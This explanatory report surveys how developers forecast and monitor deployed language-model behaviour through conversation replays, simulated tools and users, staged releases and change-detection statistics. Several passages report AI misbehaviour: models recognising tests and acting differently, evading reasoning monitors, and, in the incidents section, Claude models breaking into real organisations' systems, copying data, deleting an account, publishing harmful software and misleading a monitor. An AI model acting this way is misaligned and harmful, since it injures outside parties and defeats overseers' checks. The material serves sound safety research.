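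Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which matters because the model may behave differently in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended). A second monitor searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the answer.

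| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The figures near 100% for the conventional tests are unsurprising, because those tests included a mathematics competition and coding exercises, which are easy to identify by their format. The similarity between replays and real use is more informative. Replays even showed slightly fewer signs of awareness than real use. One possible reason, suggested in a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

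The result may not hold for newer models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that replays, like other tests, can contain inconsistencies in simulated tool responses that reveal the environment is artificial. It adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

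In a study published in November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This contradicts the natural assumption that a model will behave better in a test it recognises.

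The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Success seems to have depended more on what a model took the test to be measuring than on whether it recognised the test. When the reasoning correctly identified respect for warnings as the aim, the success rate was 61%. When it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task, the rate was 23%, perhaps because a genuine warning then looked like an attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the finding means that a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness simply by assuming that test results are too good.

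### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as other researchers have done with school mathematics problems. They still recommend separate tests for rare, severe failures.

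New kinds of failure are harder to find than known ones because an audit has to recognise them. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Their statistical claim covers only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 answers, and it assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

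The researchers used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex, and all use through the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. A hospital that runs GPT-5.4 through the API therefore learns little about its own risk from these forecasts. The researchers studied coding agents separately, using a second model to imitate the agents' tools.

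Each replay also ends after a single answer, so it cannot show how the user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates. But their graders judge only the last answer in a conversation, so they are not designed to detect harm that builds up gradually. The flattery of the GPT-4o update, for example, could do the most damage over weeks of conversation.

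Reliance on AI graders is probably the most serious limitation. The same GPT-5 grader marks both the simulated and the real answers, so the check after release compares the forecast with the grader's count, not the true number of failures. If the grader misses half of the failures in both sets, a forecast can look perfect when the true rate is twice the forecast rate.

The way the data is prepared can also mislead a grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported an apparent increase in fabricated facts, but the company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

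To detect deception, the graders also read the model's reasoning, because a model that knowingly presents a guess as a fact can be hard to catch from the answer alone. This helps only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. There are already signs of this. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz.

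### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method. When it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it described the simulation as "still experimental" and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported better results. When GPT-5.5 generated new responses in its own past conversations with users, the simulated rates of disallowed content differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2.

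The company forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and judged that rate low enough to release the model. It made these forecasts by comparing simulations of the two models, so that any bias common to both would largely cancel.

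In the same card, OpenAI admits that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the numbers were no longer comparable. Checking forecasts after release is the main difference between this method and an ordinary test, and the published procedure requires the measurements to stay unchanged until the check is done. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in future. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz complained more broadly that changes of method make many of the measurements incompatible with those in earlier system cards.

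### Public conversations and outside evaluators

Outside researchers, who lack access to private ChatGPT conversations, can instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in those answers with the rates in real use.

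The average error was 2.44 for WildChat, against 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64% of the time. This is better than chance but not reliable enough for a single comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations long predate that model.

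Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, with an error about three times as large, which makes sense because a grader can't see a model's earlier doubts in a confident answer.

WildChat is much weaker for predicting behaviour related to agents' work, such as misstating what a tool returned. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in those categories about 37 times those in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6, since they class most of their misalignment categories as related to agents, but higher errors in these categories are plausible. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

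A public dataset also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because everyday answers reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high or because both methods mostly measure ordinary quality.

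They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 could have the same bias because it comes from the same company. A judge from another developer would have been a better check.

Outside evaluators can therefore use WildChat to find common chatbot failures and roughly estimate how often they occur. The evidence that these estimates match real use comes only from OpenAI's models, because AI companies cannot share their users' private conversations with one another. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since it consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to publish a comparable check against their own private conversations, but none appears to have done so.

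## Simulated users, tools and environments for testing agents

Replaying a conversation tests a single answer, but an agent takes many actions, and each can change what it faces next. For example, after an agent cancels a booking, a search for that booking should find nothing. Developers therefore need a test environment that responds to an agent's actions roughly as the real world would.

Real tools would respond correctly, but their effects last. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that an email an agent has already sent cannot be taken back, whereas a filter can stop a harmful sentence. Williams and colleagues add that testing an unreleased model on live systems could itself cause the harm developers are trying to forecast.

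An agent's words are also hard to judge without knowing what it did. An agent that says "Your flight is cancelled" may have cancelled the right booking, somebody else's or none at all, so a tester has to be able to inspect the bookings afterwards.

### One test from start to finish

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the customer service benchmark τ-bench in which a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The task consists of an instruction describing the customer's goal and constraints, a database of flights and bookings, and the airline's policies. Suppose the instruction sets a date and a $300 limit, and the policies require the agent to get the customer's consent before charging a card.

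Only the simulated user, the model that plays the customer, has the instruction, so the agent must ask about the date and price limit. When the agent calls the search tool, a program searches the test database and returns, say, two flights, at $280 and $340. The agent describes the cheaper flight, the simulated user accepts it, and the agent calls the booking tool. The program then adds a reservation to the database and removes a free seat, so a later search would give a different result. The harness records every message, tool call and reply.

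At the end, a scoring program compares the database with the expected result, which is one reservation for the right person on the right flight. An agent fails if it booked the $340 flight or reported a booking it never made.

An agent that charged the card without asking and then booked the right flight would pass the database check. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole sequence of actions, including whether the agent respected its permissions. Zhou and colleagues note that the check may also reject a valid solution its designers did not think of.

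### Three ways to build the environment

The most realistic test environment is a working copy of the real software, running on copied data in a container or virtual machine with no connection to the live service. A command that fails in the real system will usually fail in the copy too. But copies take effort to build and maintain, and a company cannot copy its bank's software or its customers' email accounts.

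Scripted tools are small programs that imitate real tools. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a program that generates safety tests for agents, each simulated tool changes a record in memory and returns an invented result, without using real services or passwords. The scenario specifies which tools are safe to use and which would overstep the agent's authority, so a tester can see whether the agent takes a risky shortcut. Scripted tools need few resources and give repeatable results, but they can respond only in ways their programmers anticipated.

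Simulated tools may also differ from the real ones in small ways that affect an agent. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares real and simulated tools working from the same data. Replies from simulated tools based on recordings of the real tools' behavior were about three times as similar to the real replies as those from tools based only on documentation. The documentation-only tools tended to return generic error messages where the real server gave a specific code, so an agent that relies on such codes to correct its mistakes would behave differently with the real server.

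A language model can instead invent the tool's replies, so testers can include tools that would be too dangerous or expensive to copy. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) took this approach, and later tool simulators have built on it. According to Li and colleagues, even the safest agent in ToolEmu failed in 23.9% of cases, and 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified proved to be real-world risks when checked. If that share also held for the safest agent, its rate of confirmed failures would be about 16%.

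The main difficulty for a language model acting as a simulator is staying consistent with earlier changes. If an agent moves a file, renames the folder and then asks for a list of its contents, the list must reflect both changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for such simulators, cites evidence that accuracy falls as linked changes accumulate. Even a simulator that handled each change correctly 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of handling 100 in a row without a mistake.

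| Environment | What replies to the agent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | Real software with copied data | Closest to real behaviour | Cannot include most outside services |
| Scripted tools | Programs written for the test | Cheap and repeatable | Covers only anticipated cases |
| Language model | Invented replies | Can imitate almost any tool | May contradict itself |

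An environment can run a task smoothly and still poorly resemble the setting it stands for. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this resemblance "fidelity" and treats it separately from whether the environment works.

### What a tool simulator needs to know

Williams and colleagues combined a language model with parts of a working copy to simulate the tools that Codex uses. They sampled about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. They had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each session while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

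The simulator had four sources of information. The original session let it return the same reply to the same command and reproduce temporary outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A copy of the code from that time let it run commands that needed no network. It could also search a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

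To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of a turn in random order and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that cannot tell them apart should pick the simulated version half the time. The judge picked the simulated version in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the extra information and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds. Each kind appeared to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up.

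A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is good or that the judge is weak. The 11.6% shows that the judge could detect a crude simulation. But the judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may share blind spots. A reply can also look realistic without being correct. For example, if a simulated list of files omits a file that an agent is about to overwrite, the judge may not notice, and the test will miss the danger.

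A more direct check compares how often an agent misbehaves in simulation and in real use. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not compare them with its later behavior. That comparison would be a harder test, because the original session is less useful when a new model acts differently, which is also when new kinds of failure are likely to occur.

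### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 adults with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent and scoring were the same for both groups. The models were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, whereas people would object. The researchers call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more successful than they are with people.

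The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, except among OpenAI's models. The simulated users also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

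A simulated user can give a useful estimate of an agent's success rate even if it doesn't communicate like a person. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. With GPT-4o as the user, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, hardly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people, although GPT-4o communicated very differently from people. With GPT-5.1, whose style was closer, the gap was 17.2 points. Developers therefore need to check success rates directly instead of relying on how natural the conversation sounds.

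Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's online shopping tasks. The simulations overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the results. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test that relies on simulated users could miss failures that mainly affect those groups.

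### Testing chatbots' responses to suicide risk

Simulated users are especially valuable when testing on real people could endanger them. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compares an early version's ratings with those of six licensed clinicians. The clinicians and several of the researchers work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

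Clinicians wrote profiles of ten users, who differed in risk level and in how openly they would talk about it. Three language models each played all ten users in conversations with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians then judged whether the chatbot in each conversation noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI system. They marked each of these five points as best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm, or as not relevant if the user had shown no sign of risk.

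Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. An AI judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81. The higher score doesn't show that GPT-4o is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating smooths out individual disagreements. Counting GPT-4o as one more rater barely changed overall agreement, which was 0.76.

The AI judge was less dependable on the most serious failures. Bentley and colleagues tried four models as judges, and each missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. In 53% of their ratings on asking about risk, the clinicians also found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

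Clinicians were less convinced by the simulated users. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for realism was 4 for how the users presented their problems but 3 for how they communicated, and clinicians mentioned repetition as the least realistic feature. The users' apparent level of risk matched their profile in 71.6% of ratings, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended.

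The simulated users' openness about their suicide risk matched their profiles in only 36.5% of ratings, close to the one-third expected from random guessing among three levels of openness. This is a serious weakness because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and VERA-MH could not reliably simulate them. Clinicians and an AI judge can agree completely on how a chatbot treated a simulated user even if that user does not resemble any real patient.

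The developers have since made the simulated users better at remembering what they have already said, which appears to reduce the repetition. The study covered only adults, and the researchers do not yet know whether a good score means better outcomes for real users.

### When a test reaches real systems

A simulated environment protects outsiders only if the agent cannot get out of it. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection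 open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had noticed.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so did not work. That model also broke into an outside system.

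Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had no adequate process for checking that the environment was sealed, the prompts set no limits on where the models could look, and no monitor was in place to stop a run in progress. Pan and colleagues treat such incidents as reliability failures, because the test ran outside its specified conditions.

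Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, since agents often try unintended routes when the intended one is blocked, and have a live monitor end any run that goes out of bounds. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, but the factual statement becomes false, and a model that relies on it may treat real websites as part of the exercise.

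In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had described the systems they reached as simulated. But in September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Some of the evidence came from restarting the models partway through the original runs, after editing what they had seen. Mythos 5 usually continued even when the signs that the system was real were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It accessed or attacked the target in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of those with added evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero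 when the user prohibited it. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, since it stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

The open connection made the incidents possible, but it does not excuse the models' behaviour. Simulated training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that a website was fake and used this to justify reckless or dishonest actions, a habit that is dangerous when the website is real.

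A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can also mislead the software that supervises it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Some tests require internet access, so the environment cannot always be sealed. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 had internet access and submitted malicious code to a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed. In reruns, the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Tests with internet access therefore need a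 control outside the model that can stop the model.

### What a simulated result supports

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercises, in which an AI auditor played the outside world. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after their output had correctly described the environment as fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real use. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in practice, so the 31% does not predict how often Claude Opus 5 would cause severe harm outside the simulation.

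A failure in simulation still shows that a system is capable of the behaviour, which is usually reason enough to investigate. The tester should first check that the environment did not cause the failure, for example by returning an impossible result. In ToolEmu, almost a third of the reported failures turned out not to be real-world risks.

Successful tests are harder to interpret than failed ones, because a long run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the simulated conditions. If an agent gives unauthorised refunds when customers get angry, and the simulated customers never get angry, more runs will not reveal the problem.

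Comparing two versions of an agent in the same environment is more reliable than estimating how often either will fail in use, as with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6, but the ranking may still depend on the test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. Some disagreement was expected because the benchmarks covered different risks, but the model that ranks safest on one may not rank safest on another.

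Developers need some results from outside the simulation to estimate how often an agent will fail in use. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a practical model because it replaced the simulated user with people and kept everything else the same. If an agent succeeds in 85% of tasks with simulated customers and 78% of the same tasks with people, the developer can expect a success rate about seven points lower on similar tasks that only simulated customers have tried. That estimate may still be too high or too low, because people paid to play customers don't lose money when the agent books the wrong flight.

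## Staged release and monitoring in use

In a staged release, a company gives a new version of a system to a small share of its users, compares their results with everyone else's, and widens access only if the measurements stay acceptable. This can provide the first results from outside a simulation. Monitoring has to continue afterwards, because users' requests, tools and serving software keep changing. Some failures will still reach users, but they should affect fewer people and end sooner.

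### Who gets the new version first

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If the new version receives all traffic at once, 20% of all requests fail until engineers react. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. The part of the service running the new version is called the canary, and the rest is the control.

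Engineers should compare the old and new versions over the same period. Google warns against replacing the whole service and comparing results from before and after, because a test of a Monday release would compare weekend use with weekday use. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when a company retrains a model because its data have changed, requests may still be shifting during the comparison, and the new version may have learned from the same disturbance it is meant to correct.

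The canary group should also resemble the other users. A company's own staff will find obvious problems, but they may not use the product as customers do. For a chatbot, it makes sense to assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise the old version may continue a conversation that the new version started, and its answers will no longer show how it behaves alone.

Google recommends choosing at most about a dozen measurements and starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, while the canary is small. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a release needs an explicit stop condition and someone explicitly authorized to stop it.

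Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, describe the staged release of a new customer support assistant at Airbnb. They first ran real requests through the new system while customers received only the old system's answers. The new system had to meet fixed limits, including at most 1% bad responses and at least 90% correct ones. People also reviewed 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the checks that its answers were correct and supported by the sources but failed a separate risk check, so the company did not widen its release.

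When 5% of traffic was in the experiment, 1,346 users had the new assistant and 1,328 had the old one. The share of responses offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of cases that went to a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which suggests that the new assistant was not keeping people from help. The test was too small to settle whether more customers solved their problems without help, with an estimated gain of 5.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. It was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 1,346 users had suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 1 user in 450.

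If a version fails, Airbnb can return to the previous one or roll back only the faulty component. A rollback restores the software but does not recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore suggests that agents that change records should either start in shadow mode, where they propose actions without taking them, or need a person's approval. Shadow mode does not show how an agent would handle the consequences of its actions, because the actions never happen.

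The evidence that staged release prevents incidents comes mostly from ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app company, estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. The figure is self-reported, and app crashes are much easier to count than bad advice from a chatbot. Short trials also miss harms that develop slowly, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

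### Why averages hide faults

Suppose a fault touches 0.8% of requests and raises the complaint rate among them from 2% to 10%. These complaint rates are invented, but 0.8% is the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first. The complaint rate for the whole service becomes

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 10% = 2.064%.

To tell a complaint rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each group needs roughly

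n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Telling 2.064% from 2% takes about 760,000 requests in each group. Telling 10% from 2%, by comparing affected servers with unaffected ones, takes about 130.

In practice, engineers do not know beforehand which servers to compare. Suppose one of the service's 125 equally busy servers is faulty, which gives the same 0.8%. If engineers test every server at the 5% level, they should expect about six false alarms. They can compensate by making each test 125 times stricter, which raises the requirement to only about 330 requests per server, or 41,000 across the service. This is still far fewer than the 1.5 million requests needed to compare two overall averages.

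Measurements therefore have to be split by server, version and configuration, so each record must include all three. Splitting by model version alone would not have isolated Anthropic's misrouted requests, because the servers' configuration was the problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the exact versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy, along with every tool call, permission check and error.

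The same arithmetic applies to the length of a trial. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if quality falls. The new prompt would receive at least 50,000 requests on a service that handles a million a day, but only 50 to 200 on one that handles 1,000. With so few requests, the trial could easily miss a fivefold rise in complaints. Small services need longer trials, or signals more frequent than complaints.

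### Signals from a live system

One such signal comes from repeatedly sending the same test prompts to the live system. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 live model services from ten providers for more than four months. They requested one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers averaged them over several requests and measured the gap between the averages from two periods. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the requests between the periods many times and counted how often the resulting gap was at least as large as the original.

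The researchers identified 37 likely changes. Hourly testing with their method costs about 14 cents a year per service at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. Their method was also more accurate than either in laboratory tests. It needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supply them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the answers. This alternative sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts and compares numerical representations of the answers' content over time.

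Such tests let customers detect changes that a provider has not announced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, model compression and new system prompts among the possible changes. But a change in probabilities does not show whether the model became better or worse, so a developer also needs test questions with known answers. Both methods can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a prompt sent hourly will encounter it about once every five days, and averaging the results will make that one odd reply harder to detect.

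Monitoring can also detect changes in what users ask, which may come before any failure. If a support assistant tested mainly on cancellations suddenly receives thousands of questions about a new tax, the old test results are a poor guide to how well it will answer them. A company can detect this shift by comparing the mix of topics, languages and message lengths from week to week, without judging any answers.

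Automated checks of outputs range from simple code to AI judges. Airbnb's old assistant referred to invalid actions in 2.14% of the replies that Zhao and colleagues checked. In the new assistant, software checks every action's identifier against a list of valid ones, and the researchers found no such errors in about 1,000 replies. Such a comparison cannot show whether advice about a refund is right, so Airbnb uses AI judges to rate correctness, after comparing their ratings with experts' ratings.

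An agent's tool calls provide evidence of how well it is working, even when nobody can judge the final result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends monitoring which tools an agent uses and retesting it when the pattern changes. An agent that starts editing files without reading them first may already be failing, even if no user has complained. Counts of tool errors are also useful, but they miss faults that don't produce an error.

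When people correct or reject a system's work, they provide a judgement of whether the output was right, which most monitoring lacks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that such reference answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, which is a barrier to monitoring. But the rate of corrections is ambiguous, because it falls both when the system improves and when tired reviewers stop checking.

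User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as they did at Anthropic. But one participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer only when they are unhappy. Complaints therefore give a poor estimate of how often a system fails. They are more useful for comparing versions, if users of each version are about equally likely to complain.

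### An alarm that adds up small changes

Monitoring software checks each measurement repeatedly, so it needs a rule for telling a lasting change from ordinary variation. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians already have suitable rules from decades of work on detecting change. One of the oldest is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954.

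Let xₜ be the measurement in period t, μ its normal average and σ its normal standard deviation. The rule first converts the measurement to yₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations above normal. Starting from C₀ = 0, it then calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The constant k, usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. A second sum, built the same way, watches for falls.

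Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests an hour and normally receives 20 complaints, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Engineers set k = 0.5 and h = 5. An hour with 24 complaints adds about 0.4 to the sum, and an hour with 18 subtracts about 0.95, but the sum never falls below zero. If a fault raises the average to 24.4 complaints, an increase of one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 an hour and crosses the threshold h after roughly 10 hours.

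*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, compares CUSUM with a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from normal. The table shows the average number of periods before an alarm.

| Size of the change | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No change (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
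| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much faster at detecting small, lasting changes, while the simpler rule is slightly faster for large ones, so engineers often use both. With hourly measurements and a threshold of h = 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 19 days. Lowering h to 4 shortens the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from about 10 hours to 8, but false alarms then come about once a week. A company should split its data by server and version, but with 100 combinations it would have a false alarm about every five hours even at h = 5. It would have to raise the threshold and accept longer delays.

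These figures also depend on measurements being independent and their normal behaviour being known. Xie points out that neither condition is safe to assume with a language model, since users adapt to earlier answers and each reply influences the next prompt. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that rules can transfer badly between models. The researchers took rules based on dialogues with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold on a different measurement detected 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

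An alarm is useful only if somebody knows how to respond to it. Xie suggests switching to a fallback, suspending one feature or having people review the outputs. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that organisations often have no clear plan for when monitoring finds an anomaly.

### Comparing answers to detect fabrication

Some checks look for invented facts in individual answers. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an influential method based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The software asks the question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

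H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

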